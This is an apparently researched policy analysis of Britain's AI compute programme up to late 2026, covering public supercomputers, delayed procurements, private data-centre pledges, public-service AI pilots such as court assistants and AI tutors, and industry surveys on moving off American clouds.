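At London Tech Week in June 2025, Starmer promised an extra £1bn to reach the twentyfold goal. Goodman reported in the Law Gazette that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Starmer on stage that Britain was "the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure". Nvidia sells much of that infrastructure, but ministers evidently agreed with Huang. The Spending Review two days later included up to £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and in July the UK Compute Roadmap brought the two commitments together.

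Labour had therefore promised at least £1.75bn within a year of shelving £1.3bn, although it planned to spend the new money over a longer period. The main harm from the reversal was delay. Edinburgh had expected to start installing its machine in 2025, but by that October the government had not yet invited companies to bid.

### Where does the Edinburgh tender stand?

The competition to supply the Edinburgh computer is under way, about six months late, and the public will probably see little of it. In a notice to suppliers, UKRI (2025) said it expected to open the competition on 4 February 2026 and start the contract that September. It estimated that the computer would cost £300m to £330m including VAT, less than half of the project's £750m. The timetable depended on the Treasury and DSIT approving the business case.

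On 30 July 2026, UKRI added that it would "not be proceeding with the procurement process" it had described. This was a change of procedure, not a second cancellation. UKRI had decided that the contract was exempt from the Procurement Act on national security grounds, so it ran the competition outside the ordinary process. EPCC says the competition began at the end of July and expects a winner in early 2027.

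UKRI mentioned "recent government guidance" on national security but did not explain the risk. The exemption means UKRI doesn't have to publish the tender and award notices that the Act normally requires, so taxpayers may learn who won but not how the bids compared.

EPCC says the building is on schedule, but the schedule is tight. Preparatory work began in January 2026, as SCAPE Scotland's *AtkinsRéalis supports major milestone on UK supercomputer facility* reports. The main contractor was due on site on 25 May and is due to finish on 17 December 2027, according to Stotles, a website that tracks public contracts. EPCC plans to open the service by the end of March 2028, 15 weeks later, so engineers will probably have to install much of the computer while the builders are still at work.

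Scientists will also lose the machine's predecessor, ARCHER2, which EPCC runs in Edinburgh. UKRI decided to close it in November 2026, more than 12 months before the new computer arrives. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, wrote that UKRI had done this "inexplicably". He also called it disappointing that Britain had not moved faster, but saw a benefit in the delay, which has given researchers time to adapt commonly used programs to the GPUs the new machine will rely on.

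### What did Britain build?

Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, 22 months after ministers chose Bristol. Both it and Dawn were built on the scale planned. Slides from 2023 on the website of STFC, a public research council, listed more than 5,000 Nvidia chips for Isambard-AI and more than 1,000 Intel chips for Dawn.

Isambard-AI and Dawn were late by the government's own timetable. In July 2024, when both should have been running, Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn had about 400 chips available to early users, as Narayan told Parliament. The evaluators who called the speed of the projects "remarkable" were comparing them with other government infrastructure, which often takes so many years that a one-year delay is short.

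| Machine | Public cost | Size | Announced | Open to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225m | About 5,448 Nvidia chips | September 2023 | July 2025 |
| Dawn, Cambridge | Part of the first phase | About 1,024 Intel chips | November 2023 | Early users in 2024, full service in July 2025 |
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36m | About six times Dawn's performance | January 2026 | June 2026 |

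The government has given several totals for the first two machines. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for researchers, gives £300m, while an archived UK government page gives about £350m by 2030. Salmon puts the initial investment at £250m. The highest figure probably includes later running costs.

Zenith was much faster to deliver. Dell built it as an upgrade to Dawn, and Cambridge launched it on 10 June 2026, less than five months after the announcement. The university already had a site, staff and users. Much of the work may also have been done before ministers made the announcement.

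### Has the AIRR been useful?

The first official evaluation, by London Economics, is positive. Most users who answered its survey thought the benefits of the AIRR outweighed the time and resources they spent getting access, Salmon reports. About two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimated that Britain's public spending on AI compute would return £6 for every £1.

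These findings need some caution. People who receive free computing time have an incentive to praise it, and a user's "innovation" could be anything from a medical discovery to a slightly better program. The £6 is a central estimate for AI compute investments in general, not a measured return from Isambard-AI. The evaluation contract, which Contracts Finder (2025) lists at about £265,000, called for evidence on scientific output, skills, AI adoption and safety, but few of those effects could have appeared within months of the AIRR's launch.

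Prima Mente, a start-up, is using Isambard-AI to build biological models for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The University of Bristol says another start-up, Doubleword, runs trained AI models there at 90–95% lower cost than leading providers. That comparison is hard to judge because approved AIRR users don't pay for their computing time, and the university has an interest in promoting its own machine.

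### The cloud contract is late

The government's plan to rent up to £250m of cloud computing for AIRR users dates from July 2025. Renting saves the government from having to find a site and a power supply for another supercomputer, and lets it move to newer chips as cloud companies install them.

DSIT first asked suppliers for their views in December 2025. By February 2026 it had settled on a single company that would buy capacity from several cloud providers and connect it to the website researchers already use for the AIRR. The contract was due to start on 23 June 2026 and run until March 2029, with a possible extra year.

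The cloud service does not appear to have started. At the end of April, eight weeks before the planned date, the government was still paying for help with an "upcoming" competition, according to Contracts Finder's *AIRR Programme Lead and Design* (2026). In late July, DSIT (2026) still described the service as a future addition. There appears to be no public record of a winner of the competition.

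In *Cloud access call* (2026), the government instead offered small companies a trial, inviting them to apply for up to £400,000 of cloud computing per project. Applications were open for one week in July, and successful projects were due to begin setting up in August. At the maximum award, ten projects would use £4m, or 1.6% of the £250m.

### How close is the twentyfold goal?

The AIRR launched in July 2025 with 6,472 chips across Isambard-AI and Dawn, and it had the same number in April 2026. Twenty times that capacity would be equivalent to about 129,000 of those chips.

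Zenith then added about six times Dawn's capacity, or the equivalent of 6,144 Dawn chips. Even if each of those counts as one of Isambard-AI's faster Nvidia chips, and Dawn stays in service, the total is equivalent to 12,616 chips, or 1.9 times the starting point. The AIRR would still have to grow tenfold from there by 2030.

DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance among plans* (2026) used a more flattering figure, announcing that "supercomputing capacity" would "increase sixfold". That figure matches the improvement from Dawn to Zenith in Cambridge, not the growth of the AIRR as a whole.

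The next two additions should help but may not be enough. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU hour, the cloud contract could pay for about 4,000 GPUs running nonstop for three years. The new £750m supercomputer could match 37,500 of Isambard-AI's chips, but that generously assumes the entire budget buys 12,500 newer GPUs, each three times as fast.

| | Equivalent number of Isambard-AI chips | Multiple of July 2025 |
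|---|---|---|
| AIRR in July 2025 | 6,472 | 1 |
| With Zenith | 12,616 | 1.9 |
| With the cloud contract | About 16,600 | 2.6 |
| With the £750m supercomputer | About 54,100 | 8.4 |
| Target for 2030 | About 129,400 | 20 |

To reach the target, each of the 12,500 new chips would have to be about nine times as fast as one of Isambard-AI's. The roadmap set the goal at 420 "AI exaflops", a measure based on the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can tolerate. Isambard-AI's score of about 21 uses 8-bit numbers. Working with 4-bit numbers could give newer chips the required speed on paper, but not every model runs well that way. The government could therefore announce that it had met the goal while many researchers saw a much smaller improvement.

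Specialised chips make the calculation even harder, because exaflops measure only arithmetic speed, not memory speed. A very good inference chip could therefore help researchers a lot while contributing little to the official target.

### The private promises

Private companies were supposed to provide most of Britain's new AI computing power. Their promises should be considered separately from the government's because the government can't force a company to build a data centre, and researchers have no right to use one that a company owns.

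The government's main policy for attracting these companies is AI Growth Zones, areas where it offers data centre developers faster planning decisions and help getting electricity. In early 2025 it named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone. By January 2026 it had added the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

In the hardware plan, the UK government said the growth zones had "£28 billion of private investment confirmed". It gave no breakdown and did not say how much companies had spent. The total roughly matches three pledges: £10bn for Blyth in Northumberland, £10bn for South Wales and £8.2bn for Lanarkshire. If the figure comes from these pledges, "confirmed" means that companies have announced plans, which can change. The zones also did not prompt all of the investment. Blackstone, an American investment firm, announced its £10bn for Blyth in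 September 2024, a year before the North East became a growth zone.

American technology companies also pledged £31bn during Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025, including £22bn from Microsoft and £5bn from Google. These sums covered more than new computers, and about half of Microsoft's pledge was for its operations in Britain. Nvidia separately promised £2bn for British start-ups. In June 2026 the University of Bristol reported that this money was "now flowing" into four cities.

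Stargate UK was the most prominent of the September projects. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale intended to start with up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 and possibly expand to 31,000, nearly six times as many as Isambard-AI has. OpenAI planned to use them to run its models in Britain for customers with strict rules about where their data goes. In April 2026 it paused the project, blaming energy costs and regulation.

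Nscale's site in Loughton, Essex, is also behind schedule. The company announced it in January 2025 and hoped to open it in late 2026. Microsoft later agreed to use more than 23,000 GPUs there from early 2027, in what the two companies called Britain's largest AI supercomputer. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that the site was still a scaffolding yard. In September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported a shortage of power. If the article refers to Loughton, as its title suggests, the delay would be several years.

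None of this money was public, so taxpayers have not lost what the companies failed to spend. But Nscale and OpenAI could not rely on getting enough affordable electricity at the right time, even with far more money than a university. The government has to solve the same problem for its new supercomputer, though on a much smaller scale.

### What does the record imply for 2030?

| Promise | Made | Position in early December 2026 |
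|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI and Dawn, running from summer 2024 | 2023 | Fully open since July 2025 |
| Exascale machine in Edinburgh, with installation from 2025 | 2023 | Shelved in August 2024 |
| Extra £500m for AI computing | 2023 | Shelved in August 2024 |
| Twenty times the AIRR's capacity by 2030 | January 2025 | About double at most |
| £750m supercomputer in Edinburgh | June 2025 | Building under way, supplier due in early 2027 |
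| Up to £250m of cloud computing, from June 2026 | July 2025 | Small trial, no main contract apparent |
| Zenith | January 2026 | Open since June 2026 |
| Loughton data centre, open in late 2026 | January 2025 | Not open, possibly short of power until the 2030s |
| Stargate UK, starting in early 2026 | September 2025 | Paused in April 2026 |
| £28bn for AI Growth Zones | Mostly 2024 to 2026 | Amount spent not published |

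The two big public machines are a rough guide to how long the new one will take. Bristol took 22 months from being selected to reaching full service. Edinburgh expects to take about 33 months from when its project was revived, even though it already had the power supply. If ministers choose a host for the AI supercomputer in early 2027, it would open between late 2028 and late 2029 on the same timescales.

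The first phase would then miss its target of early 2028, unless the host worked as fast as Cambridge did on Zenith. The full service could still open on time, between April 2029 and March 2030.

A change of government could do more damage than a construction delay. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, possibly before the full service opens, and Labour shelved the Edinburgh machine within a month of taking office. The new supercomputer has some protection that Edinburgh lacked. The 2025 Spending Review set departments' investment budgets up to March 2030, and the government has signed £146.8m of chip contracts, which a successor might have to pay to cancel. The government has announced no contracts for the other £600m or so, so that would be the easiest part to cut.

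## What was announced for public services and AI adoption?

The largest adoption or public-service measure announced around London Tech Week was a package of more than £200m to get businesses and workers using AI. Ministers also promised AI legal assistants for the courts, a tool for jobseekers and AI tutors for schools, and a charity programme launched the Homelessness Data Lab, but none of these measures has to run on British chips.

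| Measure | Who runs it | Budget | Timing | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption package | DSIT until July 2026 | Over £200m | Announced 8 June 2026 | Several training schemes announced in Barnsley |
| Legal assistants | Ministry of Justice | None given | None given | Not yet built in June 2026 |
| Homelessness Data Lab | Homewards, LandAid and Salesforce | None given | Launched 10 June 2026 | Pilots planned in six places |
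| Jobs tool | UK government | None given | Trial of about three months from June 2026 | No published results apparent |
| AI tutors | Department for Education and the government's Incubator for AI | £300,000 per company for development | In schools by the end of 2027 | Early research stage in July 2026 |

### Where does the £200m go?

Half the adoption package is for Bridge AI, an existing scheme that will match British companies with British AI suppliers and give them practical help. Another £53m is for new projects, including an expansion of the Tech Town programme that began in Barnsley, South Yorkshire. Each AI Growth Zone also gets £5m to help local firms adopt AI and train workers, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Counting the five zones named by January 2026, these items total £178m. The government did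 not say what the remaining £22m or more was for.

Other parts of the package should cost much less. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, will chair an AI Economics Institute that tracks how AI changes jobs and growth. Thirty-three organisations, including BT and Rolls-Royce, agreed to share information about how they use AI at work.

The package is meant to help Britain become the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026) traces this aim to a lecture the Chancellor gave in March, but DSIT had already announced it in January. The government does not appear to have explained in either the January or the June announcement how it will measure progress. "Fastest" could mean the highest share of businesses using AI or the quickest rise in that share. Only one in six British businesses used AI in mid-2025,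 so the share could rise quickly and still be lower than in other G7 countries.

The clearest sign of activity since June is in Barnsley. In August the government announced two schemes there, one offering training with paid work placements and the other helping jobseekers use AI to prepare applications and get ready for interviews. In November four more projects, for groups such as care workers and builders, were awarded a total of just over £800,000, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). Even if all of that came from the June package, it would be about 0.4% of the package's funding.

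### Did 1.7 million workers get AI training?

Starmer told the conference that 1.7 million workers had received AI training, towards a target of 7.5 million by 2030. The government had already raised that target to 10 million in January. In September, Andrew Western, the employment minister, repeated the 10 million figure in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026).

The 1.7 million figure also counts completed courses rather than workers, so anyone who finished three courses is counted three times. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) bases the January total of 1,001,147 on reports from eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Barclays, of how many AI courses their staff and customers had completed since June 2025. The courses ranged from basic AI literacy to machine learning engineering. The government did not publish a breakdown by company or course, citing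 commercial sensitivity.

Some of the free courses take less than 20 minutes, according to the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. Learners must complete a course covering six basic skills, including checking AI output for mistakes, to earn a government-backed badge. But the January total covered every AI course the companies had delivered, with or without a badge.

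Companies reported about 700,000 further course completions between late January and early June, or 160,000 a month. Reaching 10 million by the end of 2030 would take about 150,000 a month, so the programme is on schedule if each completion represents a different worker. If the average worker took two courses, it has reached 850,000 people and is progressing at about half the necessary rate.

The government estimates that training 10 million workers could add more than £7.5bn a year to the economy. It assumes that each trained worker would produce 1% more, equivalent to about 16 extra hours of work a year for a full-time employee. That is a lot to expect from a 20-minute course, and the government itself calls the estimate "highly uncertain".

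### What will the legal assistants do?

At the end of December 2025, 80,200 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in England and Wales, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. Lammy hopes AI assistants will reduce the wait by helping lawyers and court staff with routine work such as legal research and case analysis. The Ministry of Justice plans to develop the assistants with legal experts and AI companies. They were "yet to be developed" when Lammy announced them, according to the New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). He gave no budget, start date or list of courts.

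A separate tool for judges was closer to use. It will help them find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. This could reduce the backlog more than faster research would, because a courtroom stands empty if a trial can't go ahead on the day. Research software shortens the wait only when preparation is delaying a case, rather than a shortage of judges, barristers or courtrooms.

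Lawyers worry mainly about mistakes. The Justice Gap's *Justice Secretary announces plans to integrate AI into Crown Courts* (2026) pointed out that AI tends to invent court cases and quotations. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but omissions are harder to catch. If an assistant summarises 500 pages of evidence and leaves out one important line, the lawyer may have to read all 500 pages to notice, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

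Lammy responded that AI would support judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers without replacing them. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, agreed, describing "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", the Law Gazette reported. People would still make the decisions, but this leaves open who would check the material behind them. The ministry did not publish the safety and ethical standards for the controlled trials it had promised, or say who would be responsible for an error that everyone missed. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said the pilot "must be thoroughly evaluated".

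### What did earlier pilots find?

British trials offer better evidence on time saved than on errors. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for routine tasks in a six-month trial and saved an average of 19 minutes a day. That adds up to about 70 hours over 220 working days. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* reports a similar saving from a separate trial with more than 20,000 civil servants. But the department's trial concentrated on office staff at headquarters, whose emails and meeting notes carry less risk than evidence in a criminal case.

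The closest precedent in the justice system is Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes probation officers' conversations with offenders. Every probation officer in England and Wales now has it. The UK government says it "could" free up 18,750 calendar days a year. If these are 24-hour days, that is 450,000 hours, or 60,000 working days of seven and a half hours. The government's figure is an estimate, although The Next Web reported it as time already being saved. The government gave no error rate for the transcripts, although a wrong word in a record of what an offender said could matter a great deal.

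Officials have tested GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the government's website, more broadly. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it a total of 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the team measured accuracy, reliability and safety as well as speed. The legal assistants should be tested on at least these measures, and on how long lawyers spend checking their output.

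### Can data predict homelessness?

Prince William's Homewards programme runs the Homelessness Data Lab with Salesforce and LandAid, the property industry's charity. More than 25 organisations are taking part, including NatWest, Bloomberg, VodafoneThree, local authorities and frontline services. They plan short projects to spot people at risk of losing their homes, speed up the response and coordinate the services that help them. According to LandAid, they will test the projects in Aberdeen, Lambeth, Newport, Northern Ireland, Sheffield, and Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole.

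The partners have said little about which data they will use. The Royal Foundation's *Prince William joins tech leaders at London Tech Week* (2026) mentions "financial signals" and digital platforms. One demonstration reportedly combined anonymised NatWest banking data with census information on a map. A map like this could show a council which neighbourhoods need more debt advice without identifying the account holders.

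To help a particular family before it loses its home, somebody has to know who the family is. Channels TV's *UK Homelessness ‘Preventable’ With AI Says, Prince Williams* (2026) reported that the project could involve sharing personal data. People might reasonably object to their bank passing on signs of money trouble, even to a charity. LandAid says the partners will use the technology "ethically and responsibly", but its launch announcement did not explain how they would get consent, who would see a warning or how someone could challenge it.

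Wrong warnings would be common even with a good tool. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 out of 100,000 households will lose their home in the next year. A tool that correctly identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 800 correct warnings and 4,950 false ones, so only about one in seven would be right. That's fine if a warning leads to an offer of advice, but a wrong warning could harm someone if a lender or landlord saw it and turned them away.

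The government has published clearer rules for a similar project of its own. In November it agreed to help Liverpool City Region combine public data to find 16- to 24-year-olds who may need help getting into work or training. The partners must complete data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments before using any personal information, and trained professionals will make every decision about a young person's support (Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026)). The Data Lab would be easier to trust if it publicly adopted the same rules.

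Homelessness charities are also involved in the Data Lab. Entrepreneurs from a start-up programme run by Crisis, one of the best-known, were due to present ideas at the launch. Whether the Lab helps people will depend partly on whether a warning leads to practical support, such as help with rent arrears or cheaper housing. The Lab announced no budget for that support and no measure of success.

### A "jobcentre in your pocket"

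The jobs tool is an online assistant that gives career advice at any hour and helps people write CVs and applications. Officials planned to trial it for about three months and hoped it would become a "jobcentre in your pocket", according to The Independent's *Starmer to unveil artificial intelligence plan to help jobseekers find work* (2026). The government also planned to open a combined jobs and careers service in England in October 2026. It is unclear whether the assistant became part of that service.

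The tool is also easy to confuse with another assistant that Anthropic is working on for GOV.UK, which uses its Claude models and starts with help for jobseekers. The two may be connected, but the government does not appear to have said so.

The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, supported digital job tools but warned that they should not replace human advisers. It said face-to-face help remained essential for the people who find it hardest to get work. Western said in September that work coaches, the advisers in jobcentres, will still help people who lose their jobs to AI, and that the coaches' training now covers AI.

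### Which 450,000 pupils will get an AI tutor?

Starmer said the government would "roll out" AI tutors to "the 450,000 children on free school meals". When DSIT first made the promise in January, it said only that the tools might reach up to 450,000 pupils a year. That figure counted only pupils in Years 9 to 11 (aged 13 to 16) who get free school meals, though children in other years get them too. By April the government had limited the tutors to Years 9 and 10 but kept the figure of 450,000.

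The tutors will cover English, maths, science and foreign languages. They are supposed to adapt to each pupil and show teachers where the pupil is struggling. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* reports that in July the government chose Eedi, Eleven Labs, Learn Anything, Medly AI, Zero Gravity and Pearson, which is working with Anthropic. An archived government page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, says there are eight companies. At £300,000 each, the total would be £1.8m for six companies or £2.4m for eight.

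That money pays only for research and development. DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* says the government would have to buy the tutors for schools separately. When Starmer promised a national rollout, the government had not yet tested the products or agreed to buy them.

The safeguards for AI tutoring tools are more detailed than those for the courts. Teachers will supervise the trials, and the tools must meet the Department for Education's safety standards. Companies can't use pupils' work to train AI models without parental permission. The government is also writing tests to check that the tools are accurate and suitable for each age group (UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*).

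It is less clear that the tutors will help pupils learn. According to Schools Week's *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, the government says private tutoring can speed up learning by up to five months, but that figure is not for AI tutors, and the government's AI tutoring plan prompted calls for more research. A bored pupil can close an AI tutor, whereas a human tutor can notice that the pupil has stopped trying. The trials should therefore compare exam results as well as survey pupils and teachers on whether they liked the software.

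### Will these services use British chips?

All these services need computing power, but nothing in the June announcements requires them to use British chips. The two suppliers named so far are American. Anthropic is Pearson's partner and the developer of the GOV.UK assistant, and Salesforce is providing AI agents to Homewards. Bridge AI favours British suppliers of AI, but a British supplier can run its software on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud.

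The tutors would also need little hardware. If each of the 450,000 pupils got 20,000 tokens of answers a week (about 15,000 words), all within 30 school hours, the tutors would need to produce about 83,000 tokens a second. The GPU in the earlier example produces 5,700 tokens a second for 100 users of a 70-billion-weight model, so 15 of them would be enough on average. Even with several times as many to handle busy periods and process the pupils' questions, the tutors would use about 1% of the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

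The new supercomputer is unlikely to run them anyway, because it is mainly for research and the current access schemes do not cover finished public services. The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme is a more plausible way to get them onto British hardware. But the government would need to combine demand from many services, and then choose British chips for them, to create a market large enough to matter to Fractile or OLIX.

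## How did industry respond, and has it changed where firms run AI?

AMD and Nebius promised up to £3.7bn between them in June 2026, but the only contracts made public are for some of Nebius's sites. In surveys, most British IT managers say they would consider leaving American cloud companies, but few of their organisations have done so. There is almost no public evidence that the June announcements changed where anyone runs AI.

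### What did the companies commit to?

AMD (2026) promised a £2bn investment in the headline of its announcement, but in the text it wrote more cautiously of "plans to invest up to £2bn" over five years, which sets a maximum but no minimum. The company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much would be cash, research or hardware.

AMD's main examples included two publicly funded supercomputers at Cambridge that use its chips. DSIT and UKRI paid for Zenith, and the energy department is paying for Sunrise, which is for nuclear fusion research. Both projects were under way before June, and AMD is a supplier to them. The newer examples were research with Imperial College London and a test system that connects AMD's processors through Oriole Networks' optical network. AMD does not appear to have reported since then how much of the £2bn it has spent.

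Nebius (2026) said it was investing about £1.7bn in three new UK sites with Nvidia hardware. It expects to reach 65 MW in the UK in 2027, but that total includes its first British site, which opened in November 2025, so the £1.7bn will buy less than 65 MW of new capacity. Nebius also gave investors the standard warning that results could differ from its plans.

A published contract covers about a third of the 65 MW. The data centre operator Kao Data (2026) announced a ten-year agreement to provide Nebius with 22 MW in Harlow, Essex. In August Vantage Data Centers (2026) announced that Nebius would also install Nvidia hardware at its campus in Newport, South Wales. By November Nebius's quarterly revenue was up 571% on a year earlier, but the company was struggling with data centre delays, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026). It is unclear whether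 the delays affect its British sites.

BT and Nscale announced their project on 23 April, before the June announcements, when Nscale (2026) said it "plans to build" up to 14 MW across three existing BT sites. The University of Bristol listed the project with the June announcements and wrote that the companies "are building" the data centres, but there appears to be no news of construction. The companies gave no cost or opening date. The data centres would extend a service for storing and processing customers' data in Britain, which BT launched in December 2025, as Reuters reported.

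Nscale has meanwhile lost an important customer for its delayed site in Loughton. Microsoft confirmed in October that it had pulled out of a deal to rent computing capacity there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale that the site would not get power until the 2030s. In July, Pratty's *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) reported that the site was waiting for a 90 MW connection. The BT project should be easier to power because it uses existing sites and needs less than 5 MW at each on average. But BT has not said how much spare electricity those sites have.

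| Company | Promise | Firm commitment | Already under way | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Up to £2bn over five years | None published | Zenith and Sunrise | Zenith open, no spending figures apparent |
| Nebius | About £1.7bn, reaching 65 MW in 2027 | Ten-year agreement for 22 MW in Harlow | First UK site | Newport site announced, delays across the company |
| BT and Nscale | Up to 14 MW on three sites | None published | BT's data service | No opening apparent |

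### More computers in Britain, but who owns them?

The pledges from AMD and Nebius could put more computing power in Britain, but British companies would not own it, because AMD is American and Nebius is Dutch. Nebius also has close ties to Nvidia, which supplies its chips and agreed in March to invest $2bn in it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026).

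BT and Nscale are British, but their planned 14 MW is about a fifth of Nebius's 65 MW, and they will also use Nvidia hardware. Nscale relies on American customers too. It named Microsoft and Anthropic as the source of a large part of its committed revenue, according to BNN Bloomberg. A British data centre company can therefore grow quickly without making British organisations less dependent on American AI.

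Foreign ownership is normal in the industry. The trade policy research centre CITP counted 348 working data centre sites in the UK at the end of 2025, with about 2 GW of capacity. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* found that a small number of global companies owned or controlled almost all of them. All of Nebius's planned capacity would equal about 3% of that 2 GW.

In the 2026 Budget, the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced a "Data Centre Covenant" that will require data centres to meet tests, including on their contribution to local communities and the UK's economic interests (Telecompaper, *UK govt announces new Data Centre Covenant*, 2026). Strict tests could require companies such as Nebius to offer Britain more than computing capacity.

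### What did each part of the industry want?

Most of the people who commented on the plan had something to sell, and they tended to stress the problem their own products address.

Chip start-ups had the most to gain from the orders. Joost Verbek of Oriole made their best argument, that selling to the government helps them win other customers.

**British cloud companies** want help getting customers away from their American competitors. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British provider Civo, argues that organisations are trapped when they can't easily move their work or predict what leaving will cost. If he is right, British chips won't bring many customers to British clouds unless switching also becomes easier. Civo is still expanding, with 40 edge data centre sites planned across the UK. The first will open in Hertfordshire in 2027 and the rest over the next three years (Woollacott, 2026,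 *Civo unveils first of 40 planned edge data center sites across UK*).

On 8 June the Scottish company Argyll opened an AI cloud service in UK data centres, using inference chips from the Silicon Valley company SambaNova rather than waiting for British ones. Capacity reports that the chips need no liquid cooling or special power supply, so Argyll can use existing buildings. That is a strong selling point while other companies wait years for grid connections, though the performance claims come from Argyll and SambaNova.

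**American cloud companies** do not appear to have responded directly to the hardware plan, but they already sell services that give customers more local control. Microsoft offers Azure Local Disconnected, a version of its cloud software that runs on a customer's own machines without a connection to Microsoft and lets customers keep familiar tools. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American hardware company that built Isambard-AI, did comment at London Tech Week. Its UK head, Matt Harris, said Britain could not outspend the largest cloud companies but could compete through smart regulation, faster decisions and an open system with many suppliers.

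Trade bodies were less prominent. techUK published an account of the government's adoption package but seems not to have published a comparable statement on the chip purchases. A newer group, the UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum, works with the government on infrastructure, skills and start-ups. Nvidia is a founding member, along with BT and Nscale, so the forum is unlikely to press for replacing Nvidia's chips.

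Security and technology advisers questioned how much sovereignty would achieve. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, which sells advice on AI, said an organisation could have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" if the best models remained under foreign control. He recommended open-weight models, smaller specialist models and systems that can switch between suppliers. Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group said that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability" (SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*). Both comments also apply to the new supercomputer.

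**Buyers** mainly want a usable alternative to their American models. NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group, PwC and the defence company Babcock have joined the organisations helping Cosine shape its British coding model. This requires little of them compared with moving their systems, and gives them a say in a possible backup. They have not said publicly that they will replace their American models with it.

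### How many have moved?

The best figures come from Civo, which would gain customers if companies left American clouds. In its 2026 survey of 1,000 UK IT leaders, 66% said they would consider switching provider to regain control of their data and infrastructure. Only 15% had successfully moved to a domestic alternative, a share Civo describes as "stalled".

A year earlier, 45% of the people Civo surveyed said their organisations were actively exploring bringing data and computing work back from overseas providers, TechInformed reported. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap suggests that much of this exploration has not yet led to a move.

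The share of companies that expected to become more deeply tied to American cloud providers rose from 12% to 28% in a year. IT Pro's *Two thirds of UK enterprises want to ditch US cloud providers* described the 28% as already in that position, but Civo's own account makes clear that this is an expectation.

Civo's figures also cover cloud computing in general, so a company counted in the 15% may have moved its customer records and left its AI with an American provider. Civo does not say in its announcement when in 2026 it carried out the survey, so the results can't show whether the hardware plan or the withdrawal of Anthropic's models changed anyone's mind.

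Red Hat, an American open-source software company, asked more directly about AI. In March 2026, 67% of its UK respondents said they had an exit strategy in case their main AI provider restricted access. Of those, 43% still expected moderate or significant disruption. Red Hat surveyed only 100 people in Britain, so the 67% could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction. The survey was also done before Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, when companies would have found out whether their plans worked.

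Procurement records would be better evidence, but no figures appear to have been published on how much AI work British public bodies have moved to domestic providers. The University of Bristol says the public sector still relies heavily on American-owned technology. Anthropic's work on the GOV.UK assistant is one example.

Named examples are scarce too:

- Revolut, a financial technology company founded in London, rebuilt its AI systems on Nebius. They help detect financial crime and handle more than a million customer support requests a month. Nebius is Dutch, and its announcement does not say which provider Revolut used before or whether the work runs in Britain.
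- Prima Mente, which the Sovereign AI Fund supports, trains and runs its biological models on Nebius as well as using Isambard-AI. A company with British public backing therefore still needs a foreign cloud provider.
- Doubleword uses Isambard-AI, where computing time is free, so its example says little about whether it would choose a British provider at market prices.

None of these is a clear case of a British organisation moving AI work from an American cloud to a commercial British one. Some companies may have moved without announcing it, especially if they handle sensitive data. But British cloud providers have good reason to advertise such customers, so the lack of examples is some evidence that there aren't many.

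### What keeps companies where they are?

The main obstacles to moving in Civo's survey were technical lock-in, complexity, contracts and cost. A company's AI may depend on a database, security system and monitoring tools from the same cloud provider. Moving only the model could mean sending data back and forth between two clouds, and moving everything is a much bigger project.

In a hypothetical example, a company spends £1m a year on AI in an American cloud. A British provider would charge 10% less, saving the company £100,000 a year, but moving would cost £300,000. The company would need three years to recover that cost.

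Fear of being cut off makes the move more attractive, though not necessarily by much. If there is a 5% chance each year of a shutdown that would cost the company £500,000, avoiding it is worth £25,000 a year. The company would then recover its costs in 2.4 years. If the British provider charged 10% more instead of 10% less, the company would lose money by moving.

Electricity prices can create a difference of about that size. Suppose a chip costs £41,000, lasts five years and uses 1 kilowatt around the clock. The purchase price works out at £8,200 a year, and electricity at 20p per kilowatt-hour adds £1,750. In a country where electricity costs half as much, the total would be about 9% lower. British providers also struggle to get grid connections, which can stop them from offering the capacity at all.

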